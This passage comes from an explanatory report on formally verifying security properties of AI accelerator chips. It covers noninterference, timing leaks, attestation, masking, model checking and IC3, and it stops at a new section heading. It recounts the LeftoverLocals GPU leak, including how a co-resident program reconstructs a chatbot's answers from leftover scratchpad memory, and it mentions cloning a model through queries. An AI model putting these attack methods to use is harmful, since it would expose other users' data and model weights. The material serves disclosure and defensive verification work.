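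*SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) defines integrity as the reverse of confidentiality, meaning that changing a public input must not change any protected data. For an accelerator, two runs that differ only in the users' requests must leave the same weights in memory, and nothing the host sends may alter the stored hash of the firmware. Engineers usually prove either property by running two copies of the design side by side. According to the paper, earlier work of this kind was limited to small hardware systems. Its own ten test designs include a floating-point multiplier with 18,128 gates, while an accelerator has thousands of multipliers.

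Noninterference can also be lost when an implementation narrows the choices its specification leaves open. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit *h*. Its possible outputs are the same whatever *h* is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs don't depend on secrets. An implementation that always outputs *h* is permitted by this specification but leaks *h*. Observational determinism avoids this problem because it constrains every pair of runs, and narrowing the choices cannot create a new pair that violates it.

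### LeftoverLocals, a missing property in real GPUs

GPU programming rules permit a read of uninitialised memory to return another user's data, so a GPU can follow the rules and still leak. Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed the resulting scratchpad leak as LeftoverLocals on 16 January 2024. Their test was an experimental version of noninterference. One program fills the scratchpad with a known value, such as 123, and another user's program reads the scratchpad without writing to it first. If the second program reads 123, the GPU leaks. They tested 11 devices from seven vendors, and models from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm leaked. Google also found affected GPUs from Imagination.

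To reconstruct a chatbot's answer, the attacker first has to identify the model. A listener can collect about 80 megabytes of weights during one pass through the model that Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked, enough to recognise a publicly available model. The listener then waits for the model's last layer. The input to that layer is only about 4 kilobytes and fits entirely in the scratchpad, so the attacker can use it with the public weights to compute the chatbot's answer.

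Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no unified security specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data. The best they found was a clause in the standard for Vulkan, a GPU programming interface, which forbids implementations from breaking the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory. They concluded that several platforms violated this clause. *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), a vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions of Vulkan and of a similar standard, OpenCL, among the affected products.

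Requiring every program to be followed by a clearing isn't enough either. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared the scratchpad after each program, but it used a separate program to do so. An attacker's program could run in between and read the secret, even though the driver followed the rule. To prevent this, clearing has to finish before anyone else's program can start, which noninterference requires without mentioning clearing.

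The vendors responded at different speeds.

| Vendor | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | A fix in its December 2023 software release |
| AMD | A protective driver mode from May 2024, with updates for more products in 2025 |

AMD leaves its protective mode off by default because it expects the mode to reduce performance, so an administrator has to turn it on. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver clears the scratchpad as well as the registers when processes take turns. In May 2025, Linux kernel developers added an option to keep the turn-taking but skip the clearing. Turn-taking and clearing are separate properties, and turn-taking alone would not stop the toy chip's leak.

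### When time is an output

Noninterference covers only the observations that its specification lists, and people often forget to list time. Suppose an accelerator skips multiplications by zero to save energy, and otherwise does one multiplication per tick. A layer with 1,000 weights takes 700 ticks if 300 of them are zero and 990 ticks if ten are. The answers are correct and every access rule holds, but anyone with a clock can count the zeros. The missing requirement is that the completion time *T* depends only on the public input *p*:

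*T*(*p*, *s*) = *T*(*p*, *s′*) for all secrets *s* and *s′*

This is ordinary noninterference with completion time as the observation. *VeriCHERI* works on the RTL, so it found a weakness to a possible timing attack that a model of the instruction set alone could not represent. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) used formal verification on a microcontroller, a small chip with a processor and peripherals, and found a new attack that records a victim's memory accesses without access to a hardware timer.

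Making every operation take the same time would be slow. A compromise is a leakage contract, which lists the values that timing may depend on and leaves it to programmers to keep secrets out of them. *Granite* (2026) proves that a small processor with branch prediction satisfies such a contract and is functionally correct. It also proves that programs that pass a certain software check do not leak secrets when run on that processor. An accelerator's contract might let timing depend on the size of a matrix but not on the numbers in it. The zero-skipping chip would fail this contract unless its maker decided that the number of zeros was not worth protecting and changed the contract to let timing depend on it.

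Some leaks can only be described by comparing more than two runs of a program. Modern processors speculate, executing instructions before they know whether the program will reach them. To describe the resulting leaks, Cheang (2023), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, compares four runs. If two runs without speculation look the same to the attacker, the corresponding two runs with speculation must also look the same. The property therefore covers only the leaks that speculation adds.

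### What the chip may reveal

Strict noninterference between the weights and the user would make an accelerator useless, because it would have to give the same answers whatever model it was running. The specification must therefore allow some release of information, which researchers call declassification.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe a definition that fits this case, delimited release. The specification names an expression that the user may learn, and the proof has to show that the user learns nothing more. If *f*(*W*, *x*) is the answer of a model with weights *W* to the query *x*, the requirement is:

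if *f*(*W*, *x*) = *f*(*W′*, *x*) for every query *x* that the user sends, then the user's observations are the same with *W* and *W′*

Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. With the query (1, 1), the weights (3, 5) and (2, 6) both give 8. The chip passes if the user can't tell which pair it holds, so it fails if one pair takes a clock cycle longer or if the user can read data left over from the calculation.

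But a user who sends (1, 0) and then (0, 1) gets the answers 3 and 5, which are the entire model, and the chip has still met its specification. Islam and colleagues list cloning a model through repeated queries among the known threats to AI accelerators. Cloning a large model takes far more queries, but the proof does not prevent it. A limit on the number of queries or on outgoing data has to be a separate property.

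Sabelfeld and Sands sort such policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where it happens and when. Their example of a partial policy lets a shop log four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which four digits are logged, a few purchases reveal the whole number. A compromised host has similar control if it can tell an accelerator which block of memory to return as "results". The SL5 standard's drafters worry about composition attacks of this kind.

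A policy about where information may flow is useful for encrypted links. Weights may go to the encryption circuit, which may send data off the chip, but the weights must not reach the link directly. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes this type of policy, called intransitive noninterference, as one that lets information flow through specific channels. For keys, it matters when they are released. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's GPUs release their session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

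Encryption also exposes a flaw in delimited release. Suppose the policy permits the user to see the encrypted weights. With a fixed key, different weights always have different encrypted forms, so two runs with the same encrypted form must have the same weights. The proof compares only such runs, so a chip that prints the plain weights would pass. Sabelfeld and Sands give a similar example, which the definition also accepts, of a program that releases the hash of a password and then, whenever no other password has that hash, the password itself. The definition doesn't account for how hard it is to reverse encryption or a hash, so that argument has to come from cryptography.

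### Boot, attestation and replay

Some security properties involve an exchange between a chip and other parties, with an attacker who can intercept, repeat and forge messages.

For secure boot, the property is that if the chip runs firmware *f* at time *t*, it verified a signature on *f* before *t*. *f* must mean the firmware's contents. If it means "whatever is stored at this address", an attacker can let the chip check genuine firmware and then replace it before it runs.

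For attestation, the verifier sends a fresh random number *n* with each request. The property is:

if the verifier accepts a report with firmware hash *h* and number *n*, then the named chip signed that report after the verifier chose *n*, and its firmware had the hash *h* when the chip measured it

Without *n*, an attacker could save a report from last week, install other firmware and send the old report again.

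The same attack works on external memory, even if its contents are encrypted. Suppose a chip has a limit on how much training computation it may perform, and keeps its running count in external memory. An attacker copies the encrypted count when it is 1,000 and puts the copy back when the count has reached 9,000. The chip decrypts the copy without error and continues from 1,000. To rule this out, the specification has to require that every read either returns the value the chip last wrote to that address or raises an alarm. To meet that requirement, the chip needs some trusted storage of its own, such as a counter that changes with every write.

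Protocol proofs have their own tools, such as the Tamarin prover, which *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) describes. Users write the protocol as a set of rules and state the property either as a formula about runs or as a claim that an observer can't tell two systems apart. Researchers have used Tamarin on TLS 1.3, which secures web traffic, on 5G authentication and on an attestation protocol for security chips. It uses an idealised model of cryptography, in which nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Such a proof also assumes that the chip's signing key stays inside the chip, which has to be established by the key-access invariant and a noninterference proof about the circuit.

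### Secrets in random pieces

An attacker who measures a chip's power use or touches its wires with fine needles can learn something about the values those wires carry. Masking defends against this by splitting each secret into random shares. To mask a secret bit *x*, the chip picks a random bit *m* and stores two shares, *x*₀ = *m* and *x*₁ = *x* ⊕ *m*, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever *x* is, so an attacker needs both shares to work out *x*.

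An ordinary comparison of two runs would reject this design, since with *m* fixed, *x*₁ changes whenever *x* does. The right property concerns probabilities. A circuit is *d*-probing secure if, for every choice of at most *d* wires,

the joint probability distribution of their values is the same for every secret

The two shares are therefore secure against one probe but not against two.

Designs go wrong in the calculations on shares. To multiply two masked bits *x* and *y*, a circuit might compute one share of the product as *x*₀*y*₀ ⊕ *x*₀*y*₁, which equals *x*₀*y*. The wire carrying this value is always 0 when *y* is 0 and is 1 half the time when *y* is 1, so a single probe reveals *y* after a few runs. To prevent this, the circuit can add a fresh random bit *r* to both shares of the product, so that it cancels out at the end. If the circuit computes *x*₀*y*₀ ⊕ *r* first and then adds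 *x*₀*y*₁, no wire in this calculation depends statistically on *y*. If it adds *r* last, a wire still carries *x*₀*y*₀ ⊕ *x*₀*y*₁ and leaks *y*.

Both orders give the same result, so a design tool might swap them to save space, and a check that the two circuits compute the same function would still pass. Real wires can also switch between values within a tick before they settle, so stricter versions of the definition assume that a probe reveals every stored value that feeds into the wire.

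Probing security is easy to confuse with a simpler property. *SLED-IFV* includes a masked multiplier among its test cases, but checks only whether the final, unmasked product depends on the choice of masks. This matters for correctness but doesn't show whether an intermediate wire reveals the secret.

### Guarantees of service and limits on activity

Availability properties state what the chip must eventually do. Clarkson and Schneider give the basic form, in which every request at a time *t* gets a response at some later time *t′*. No finite test can refute this, because the response might still come. A deadline is more useful because a single late response disproves the property. For example, if the memory controller must respond to each tenant within 1,000 ticks, whatever the other tenants do, the property becomes *t′* ≤ *t* + 1,000. A one-second limit on the mean response time in each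 run is also a property of single runs, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

Limits on activity protect the chip's power supply. When too many circuits switch at once, the voltage can dip and cause errors, which a malicious tenant might provoke on purpose. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of stored bit *i* at tick *t*, a limit *K* on switching activity is

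Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) − *s*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ *K*

A 32-bit register changing from all zeros to all ones adds 32 bit changes to the sum. A chip could enforce the limit by restricting how many of its multipliers may start in the same tick, and engineers could prove that the limit always holds. The theorem would cover the number of bit changes but not the power used, because some wires take far more energy to switch than others, and their lengths are unknown until the chip is laid out.

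### Wishes without a specification

A proof of noninterference can exclude leaks through the outputs and timing in the model, but it can't show that a chip has no side channels at all. Noninterference has to be stated for a specific list of observations, and that list can't include measurements no one has thought of yet.

"The chip runs no dangerous model" is harder still. Goguen and Meseguer divide security work into four stages: finding out what a community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the system model meets the requirement. Only the last is purely mathematical. For this property, nobody knows how to complete the second stage. Inside the accelerator, a dangerous AI model and a harmless one are both tables of numbers that go through the same multipliers. The danger depends on what people can do with the model's answers, which nobody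 knows how to express as a formula about the weights.

One could prove that a chip refuses every model whose hash is on a list of banned models, but a user could evade the list by changing the last digit of one weight, which gives practically the same model a new hash. A list of approved models and a limit on the amount of computation are both harder to evade, and engineers can state both precisely. Someone still has to decide which models to approve and how much computation is too much, and a proof about the chip can't show whether those decisions are right.

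## How does a computer prove a property of a chip?

A verification tool translates the chip and the property into logical formulas, then searches for a way the chip could violate the property. The toy chip, with its scratchpad word S and ownership register O, is small enough to work through by hand. A tool should find that the first design leaks tenant A's data to tenant B, and prove that the repaired design doesn't leak in runs of any length.

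### Turning the chip into formulas

The tool first models the RTL as a transition system. The system consists of the chip's stored bits, a formula Init(*s*) that is true if the chip can start in state *s*, and a formula *T*(*s*, *s′*) that is true if the chip can go from state *s* to state *s′* in one clock tick. The toy chip starts with S = 0 and A as the owner, and *T* describes its three commands: a write puts a value *v* in S, a switch changes O, and a read changes nothing.

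The formulas leave open which command arrives at each tick and which value *v* it carries. The tool therefore has to account for every possibility, which covers anything the tenants might do.

Noninterference compares two runs of the chip, but a transition system describes one run at a time. Engineers therefore build a larger system from two copies of the chip, which is called self-composition. Both copies receive the same public inputs, and only the secret inputs may differ. One run of the larger system corresponds to two runs of the chip, so noninterference becomes the ordinary property that the two copies' visible outputs always match.

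In the toy example, both copies get the same commands at the same ticks. The values *v*₁ and *v*₂ that A writes to the two copies may differ, but B writes the same value to both. O depends only on the commands, so the copies can share it. The state of the pair is then S₁, S₂ and O, which total 17 bits. The property is that both copies return the same value whenever B reads.

Properties that compare four runs, such as those for speculation, need four machines. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes the standard scheme, which uses two copies of a simple processor that completes one instruction per tick and two copies of the real design. All four run the same program, and within each pair only the secret memory differs.

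### Searching for a leak

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. For three steps, the tool gives a SAT solver this formula, in which ∧ means "and":

Init(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ *T*(*s*₂, *s*₃) ∧ Leak

Leak is the condition that B gets different values from the two copies in at least one of the three steps. Any solution specifies a complete attack, including every command and every stored bit.

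The solver picks a value for one bit and works out the consequences. For example, if it picks B as the owner in *s*₁, the first command must have been a switch, so both copies of S are still 0. When its choices lead to a contradiction, it adds a condition that permanently rules out the combination responsible.

With one or two steps, the formula for the first design has no solution. B can't read until the owner has switched, and if the switch is the first command, A has not yet written anything. With three steps, the solver finds the leak:

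| Step | Owner | Command | S₁ before | S₂ before | What B sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | write 201 in one copy, 7 in the other | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 2 | A | switch owner | 201 | 7 | nothing |
| 3 | B | read | 201 | 7 | 201 in one copy, 7 in the other |

Kunz and colleagues report that bounded model checking can often handle designs with tens or hundreds of thousands of inputs, outputs and stored bits in a short time. Companies use it mostly to hunt for bugs, because it doesn't check what happens after the last step of the search. On a chip that runs at a billion ticks per second, a search of 100 steps covers a tenth of a microsecond.

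A leak can take longer to appear than the search covers. Suppose a scratchpad has 4,096 words and clears them one per tick when the owner changes, but a mistake in the counter makes it miss the last word. The shortest attack takes more than 4,000 ticks, and a search of 100 ticks from reset ends before the first clearing finishes.

### Proof by induction

The repaired toy chip has a new bit, P, which starts at 0. The chip now takes two ticks to change owners. In the first, it sets S to 0 and P to 1. In the second, it ignores all commands, so nobody can write, and hands S to the other tenant.

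| P | Command | Next S | Next P | Next O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | write *v* | *v* | 0 | unchanged |
| 0 | read | unchanged | 0 | unchanged |
| 0 | switch owner | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| 1 | any | unchanged | 0 | the other tenant |

A bounded search finds no leak in this design, however many steps it covers. To prove that there is none, the tool needs an inductive invariant. This is a statement Inv that satisfies three conditions, which Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, give in this form:

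1. Init → Inv: the statement is true in every starting state.
2. Inv ∧ *T* → Inv′: if it is true in one state, it is true in the next.
3. Inv → property: if it is true, the property holds.

A SAT solver can check each condition separately by searching for a counterexample. None of these searches looks further than one tick ahead.

An obvious candidate is "O = B implies S₁ = S₂". It is true in the starting state, and it guarantees that B's reads match. It is also true in every state the chip can reach. But it fails the second condition, because the solver finds this state:

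O = A, P = 1, S₁ = 201, S₂ = 7

The candidate holds here because A is the owner. One tick later, B is the owner and the copies still differ. The real chip can never reach the first state, since it sets P to 1 only in the same tick that it sets S to 0. But the candidate doesn't mention P, so the solver can't exclude that state. Engineers call such a state a counterexample to induction. It shows that the invariant is too weak, though the chip may still be secure.

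The remedy is to add the missing fact, "P = 1 implies S₁ = S₂". The two statements together are true at the start, when both copies hold 0. Only five kinds of step remain to check:

| Step | Why both statements are still true afterwards |
|---|---|
| A writes while P = 0 | A is still the owner and P is still 0, so neither statement requires anything |
| B writes while P = 0 | Both copies receive the same value |
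| Either tenant reads while P = 0 | Nothing changes |
| The firmware requests a switch while P = 0 | Both copies of S become 0 |
| P = 1, with any command | The copies were equal because P was 1, and S doesn't change |

This completes the proof, because B reads only when O = B, and S₁ = S₂ in every such state. B therefore reads the same value whatever A wrote.

The invariant allows some states that the pair can't reach. The pair now has 18 stored bits, or 262,144 conceivable states, of which it can reach 65,794. The invariant allows 66,304. One of the 510 extra states has P = 1 and the value 5 in both copies. This state is unreachable but harmless, so the proof doesn't need to exclude it. Being able to leave such states in matters for large designs, where nobody could write down the exact set of reachable states.

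The proof also shows why the chip has to block writes while P = 1. Without that rule, the last step in the table fails, because A could write 201 in the same tick that ownership passes to B. A single switch command can put the chip in the state where this happens, so this time the counterexample is a real attack.

A method called *k*-induction sometimes works without the added fact. It assumes that the candidate is true in *k* consecutive states and proves it for the next one, while a bounded search covers the first *k* states. For the toy, *k* = 2 is enough, because no state can come before the one that caused the trouble. That state has P = 1 and different values in the two copies, but the tick that sets P to 1 also clears S. If the chip could wait with P = 1 for any number of ticks, say until some other circuit is idle, that state could repeat indefinitely. Increasing *k* would not help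 then, and someone would have to supply the missing fact.

Bounded search and induction work well together. Cheang tested them on short programs that leak data through speculative execution. Five steps of bounded search were enough to find the leaks, and one-step induction proved the programs secure once they contained a barrier against speculation.

Another industrial method, interval property checking, examines a short window of time but lets the window begin in any state. A property that holds from every state also holds from every reachable state. According to Kunz and colleagues, engineers used the method to verify large parts of Infineon's TriCore, an automotive processor with more than 130,000 lines of source code, and proved almost every property within a few minutes. The drawback, as in the toy example, is that many of the failures the tool reports begin in unreachable states, and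 engineers have to find the invariants that exclude them.

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) applied formal analysis to information leaks in processors. The method leaves the program unspecified, so the solver searches over all programs for one that reveals a secret. It found a new attack, called Orc, on simple processors that many had considered safe from such leaks. The cache in these processors makes a read wait if an earlier write to the same address is unfinished, and an attacker can use this delay to learn about secret data.

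### Finding the invariant automatically

Finding invariants by hand is slow and may be the hardest part of the proof for a large design. The IC3 algorithm, also known as property-directed reachability, searches for them automatically. It dates from 2011 and is now the leading method for hardware.

IC3 builds a series of sets of states, called frames. F₀ contains only the starting states. F₁ contains every state that the chip can reach within one tick, F₂ every state within two ticks, and so on, but each of these frames may also contain unreachable states. The algorithm keeps removing unreachable states that could lead to a violation. On the repaired toy, the search could go like this:

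1. F₁ begins as the set of all states in which "O = B implies S₁ = S₂". The solver finds a state in F₁ that leads to a leak. It is the same one as before, with O = A, P = 1, S₁ = 201 and S₂ = 7.
2. The solver checks whether the chip can get from F₀ to this state in one tick. It can't, so the algorithm may remove the state from F₁.
3. Removing states one at a time would take too long, so the algorithm drops details from the description for as long as the chip still can't get there. It might end up with "P = 1 and the last bit of S₁ is 1", which removes 32,896 states from F₁ at once.
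4. The algorithm repeats this for other bits and pushes each new fact into later frames if it remains true there.
5. When two neighbouring frames contain the same states, that set is an inductive invariant, and the proof is finished.

If the chip can reach a dangerous state from a state in the previous frame, the algorithm tries to exclude that earlier state. A chain of such states that leads back to a starting state is a real attack.

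Each check in IC3 spans at most one tick. *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm* (2025) gives the central check as *F* ∧ *c* ∧ *T* ∧ ¬*c′*, where ¬ means "not". A solution is a state in frame *F* that satisfies the new fact *c* but has a successor that doesn't. If the solver finds no solution, *c* still holds after the tick. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, report that a solver typically answers such queries within milliseconds, though a proof may need a great many.

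The third step, generalisation, largely determines whether IC3 succeeds. *A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can fail. If the algorithm drops too few details, it removes only a handful of states and soon meets many similar ones. If it drops too many, the new fact is true for the first few ticks but false later, so it can't be part of an invariant.

Fan and colleagues give an example of the second mistake. They built two small controllers that move through three phases (idle, work and done) and wanted to prove that both finish at the same time. A conventional tool had to exclude a state in which one controller was done and the other was still working. It concluded that the last bit of the first controller's phase number is always 0. This is true after one tick, because the controller can't be done so soon, but becomes false when the controller finishes. The useful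 fact is that both controllers are always in the same phase. In their system, a language model suggests facts of this kind and the solver checks each one, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

Security proofs need many such equalities between the copies, which are awkward to prove with a tool that works on single bits. To prove that two 32-bit registers are equal, the tool has to rule out two combinations for each bit, or 64 in all. Tan and colleagues adapted IC3 to two-copy proofs in two ways. They added a bit for each pair of registers that shows whether the two differ, so the algorithm can establish equality in one step. They also used the symmetry between the copies. When the algorithm shows that a state is unreachable, it can rule out the state with the two copies swapped without extra work.

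Given an hour per design, their version proved that eight of ten test designs take the same time regardless of the secret data. None of the ten has this property for all inputs, so the researchers restricted the inputs. For one of the processors, for example, they allowed only programs without branches. Their version was between 2 and 49 times as fast as the better of two existing tools.

The number of stored bits was a poor guide to how hard the proof would be. Two copies of the Rocket processor have 9,026 stored bits, and the proof took about two seconds. Two copies of a floating-point multiplier have 512, but after an hour the best result covered only 15 ticks. Su and colleagues note that tools like theirs, which work on single bits, are relatively inefficient with arithmetic. This is a problem for accelerators, which consist largely of multipliers and adders.

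Since no method is best for every problem, competition tools run several at once. The portfolio version of rIC3 uses 16 parallel processes: 11 run variants of IC3, four run bounded model checking and one runs *k*-induction. It solved 245 of 319 problems from a 2024 competition. Even good tools leave many problems unsolved. After Zhou and colleagues improved how rIC3 chooses a generalisation strategy, it solved 653 of 914 competition problems with an hour for each, up from 603 with the standard settings.

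A tool that fails in this sense has run out of time or memory, so the property is neither proved nor disproved. A wrong answer would be worse, but users don't have to trust the search, because once a tool has found an invariant, a separate and much simpler program can check the three conditions. Su and colleagues used such a program to certify all of their tool's results.

### Following secrets with labels

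Running two copies of the design doubles the number of stored bits. Information-flow tracking avoids this by keeping one copy and adding labels, often called taint bits, that mark which values may depend on a secret. Each gate gets a small extra circuit that computes the label of its output from its inputs. If a visible output can never carry the "secret" label, the design satisfies noninterference.

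The toy example needs only one label, *L*, on the scratchpad word. A's write sets *L* to 1. B's write sets it to 0, and so does clearing S, because the constant 0 contains no secret. The property becomes "O = B implies *L* = 0", and the induction again needs a second statement, "P = 1 implies *L* = 0". Since *L* doesn't depend on the value of S, the tool can leave S out and track only *L*, O and P, which reduces the state from 18 bits to three.

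Simple labelling rules can raise false alarms. Suppose the engineer clears S by XORing it with itself (S ⊕ S), a common way to set a register to zero. The result is always 0, but a simple labelling rule marks it secret because both inputs are secret, and the tool then reports a leak that doesn't exist. A two-copy proof avoids this false alarm because both copies hold 0 after the operation.

More precise rules avoid some false alarms. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, so a secret on the other input can't affect the result. A rule that uses the public input's value will label the output secret only when that input is 1. Such rules make the tracking circuit larger, and they would still raise a false alarm for S ⊕ S, because each gate's rule doesn't account for how its two inputs are related. Tan and colleagues conclude that labels and two-copy proofs offer different trade-offs,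 and that two-copy proofs remain the most precise method.

Plain tracking always flags encryption, because the encrypted output depends on the secret. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, Tan, Fisseha and colleagues checked a small unit that decrypts its inputs, computes with them and encrypts the result. They replaced the encryption circuit's finished output with an arbitrary value unrelated to the secret, which removes the permitted flow and leaves any others in place. Their cipher works in ten rounds. In a version that reuses one circuit for all ten, they replaced the output only in the last round, because replacing it earlier would have made the check miss a design that exposes half-encrypted data.

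The researchers tested seven versions of the unit with a commercial tool. It proved each of the three secure versions in a tenth of a second, since no path from the secrets to the outputs was left after the replacement. It found the leak in each of the four flawed versions in less than seven minutes. One flawed version returned early when it multiplied by zero. Another stored positive and negative results in separate caches, so an attacker could learn a number's sign from how long later operations took. The researchers let the cache begin in any state so that the tool could find this leak quickly. If the cache had started empty, the tool would have had to follow a very long run until it filled up.

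Many commercial tools check for flows along a path that the user selects, for example from the key register to the debug port. This works well if the user selects the right path, but Fadiheh and colleagues object that choosing suspicious paths requires thinking like an attacker, so the check may miss a leak that nobody has imagined. Their method requires the user to state only what is secret and what the attacker can observe.

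### Putting the labels in the source code

Labels can also be part of the hardware language. SecVerilog extends Verilog, a standard language for RTL, with security types. The designer labels each storage element, and a type checker rejects the program if information could flow from a secret element to a public one. The check runs before the chip is made and adds no circuits to it.

In the toy example, S sometimes holds A's secret and sometimes B's public data, so no fixed label suits it. SecVerilog lets a label depend on other signals, and the correct label here is "secret if O = A and P = 0, otherwise public". With the label "secret if O = A", the checker would reject the repaired design, because S would become public when the owner changes and the label doesn't record that the chip has already cleared S. The correct label contains exactly the same information as the invariant, so the designer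 has to know why the chip is secure in order to write it.

Type checking is fast, but Tan and colleagues note that it is less precise than a symbolic search and can easily reject secure designs. Kunz and colleagues add that violations are hard to debug and that a different security property may require new labels throughout the design. They also describe HyperFlow, a complete system written in a language with security types. It blocks many kinds of attack, including those that exploit timing and speculation, but it is much slower, uses much more memory, and requires drastic changes from the hardware to the operating system.

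These demands may be acceptable for a small, new security block, but adding labels to thousands of registers would be much harder for an accelerator company with years of existing Verilog.

### Proofs that people write

In theorem proving, a person writes the argument and a computer checks it. Systems such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle fill in many routine steps, but the person chooses the definitions, the invariants and the structure of the proof. In Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so errors in the rest of the system can't make a false theorem pass.

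A proof in Rocq can be more general than the automatic proof about the toy, which covers one 8-bit word and two tenants and must be redone for any other size. One could state the theorem for any number of words of any width and any number of tenants, and prove it once by induction on the sequence of commands. The case analysis would look much like the table for the toy, but each case would cover all sizes.

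Rocq can only prove theorems about things it can represent, and standard hardware languages were not designed for this. Kami and Kôika, both developed at MIT, are hardware languages embedded in Rocq. The designer describes a circuit as a set of rules, each of which reads some registers and updates others. The toy could have one rule that clears S and another that changes the owner. The real circuit carries out many rules in the same tick, but the languages guarantee the same outcome as carrying them out one after another. A person can therefore reason about one rule at a time.

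Kami emphasizes modular proofs. If someone proves that a cache behaves like a simple memory, the proof about the rest of the system can use the simple memory instead. Such methods have produced verified processors. Kôika gives the designer more control over what happens in each tick. Its compiler has its own Rocq proof that the circuit it generates behaves as the rules specify. The proof doesn't cover the step that prints this circuit as Verilog text, but that step is short and simple.

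Kunz and colleagues rate theorem proving highly for the size of system it can handle and the range of properties it can cover. But it requires manual effort and experts, so large chip makers reserve it for critical parts such as floating-point units, which have received special attention since Intel's Pentium processor was found to get some divisions wrong. The mathematical model in the proof may also differ from the chip the factory builds. Generating the RTL from the proven model would close this gap, but hardware designers are reluctant to accept this because they want to optimise the RTL themselves.

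| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Finds short attacks quickly | No guarantee beyond the last step |
| Induction with invariants supplied by hand | Covers runs of any length with short checks | Someone has to find the invariants |
| IC3 | Finds invariants automatically | May run out of time, especially with arithmetic |
| Information-flow tracking | Needs only one copy of the design | False alarms |
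| Security types | Fast checks while the designer writes the code | Labels throughout the design, and false alarms |
| Theorem proving | Covers designs of any size and very general properties | Expert labour |

### When the design is too large

Each additional stored bit doubles the number of conceivable states, a problem known as state explosion. A 16-kilobyte scratchpad has 131,072 bits. Two copies have 262,144, and the number of their conceivable states has about 79,000 digits. Kunz and colleagues estimated in 2023 that automatic proofs for runs of any length could handle up to a few hundred stored bits, while typical modules have hundreds of thousands. The proofs about the Rocket processor show that this limit is too low for some designs, but the tools still can't handle a complete accelerator directly, so engineers must divide the design or simplify it.

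#### One word instead of thousands

The tool can simplify the scratchpad that clears 4,096 words, one per tick. The words don't affect each other, so the tool can keep only the word at an arbitrary address *j*. If the proof assumes nothing about which address *j* is, it holds for every address.

Let *C* be the number of words that the chip has cleared so far. While P = 1, the chip clears the next word at each tick, and it changes the owner once *C* = 4,096. The invariant for the word at address *j* has two parts:

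- O = B implies S₁[*j*] = S₂[*j*]
- P = 1 and *C* > *j* imply S₁[*j*] = S₂[*j*]

Addresses run from 0 to 4,095, so *C* exceeds every address *j* by the time the owner changes. The second part then gives the equality that the first part needs. With 32-bit words, the model has 91 bits instead of more than a quarter of a million: 64 for the two copies of the word, 13 for *C*, 12 for *j*, and one each for O and P.

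If the chip changes the owner one tick too early, the solver immediately produces the case *j* = 4,095, the last word. A bounded search from reset would need more than 4,000 steps to find the same mistake.

#### Dividing the proof

Compositional verification proves each module separately, under assumptions about its neighbours. The proof for the toy example assumes that ownership switches at the same ticks in both copies. The scheduler, the part of the firmware or hardware that decides when to switch, has to satisfy this assumption, so a second proof has to show that its decisions don't depend on A's data. Without the second proof, a leak through the timing of the switch could go undetected.

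Modules often depend on each other, which can make the argument circular. If the proof that the scratchpad is secure assumes the scheduler is correct, and the proof that the scheduler is correct assumes the scratchpad is secure, neither property has been proved. The usual solution is for each proof to rely only on the other module's behaviour at earlier ticks, so that the combined argument is an induction over time.

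The boundary between hardware and software is a useful place to divide a proof. In their work on low-trust architectures, Tan and colleagues proved by hand that no program can leak data if every secure instruction meets certain requirements, for example that its running time doesn't depend on secrets. The automatic tool then had to check only the small circuit that executes these instructions, not whole programs. This worked because only that circuit holds unencrypted data. In a GPU, such data pass through most of the chip.

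#### Leaving out detail

Abstraction replaces part of a design with something simpler. For example, the tool can replace a multiplier with a box that may return any number, as long as it returns the same number for the same inputs. If the property holds with every such box, it holds with the real multiplier, and the solver doesn't have to model multiplication. If the proof fails, the counterexample may be false because it relies on the box returning a wrong product, such as 17 for 2 times 3. The engineer then has to restore some of the detail. Su and colleagues describe a way to automate this process for the constraints that define a design's environment. The tool starts without any constraints and restores the ones it needs to rule out false counterexamples.

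An abstraction is safe only if it allows everything the real circuit can do. Suppose the real multiplier finishes early when one input is zero, but the simplified box that replaces it in the proof always takes one tick. The proof about the simplified design can be valid while the real chip's timing still reveals which weights are zero. A safe box must be allowed to take different amounts of time for different inputs. The proof that timing is independent of the weights will then fail, which is the correct result because the real chip's timing does depend on them.

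## What has been proved about AI accelerators?

Researchers have proved a few security properties of AI accelerators, all for small or experimental designs. There seems to be no published security proof for the accelerator circuits themselves in the chips that data centres buy, although the makers use formal tools internally.

### Does the running time depend on the model?

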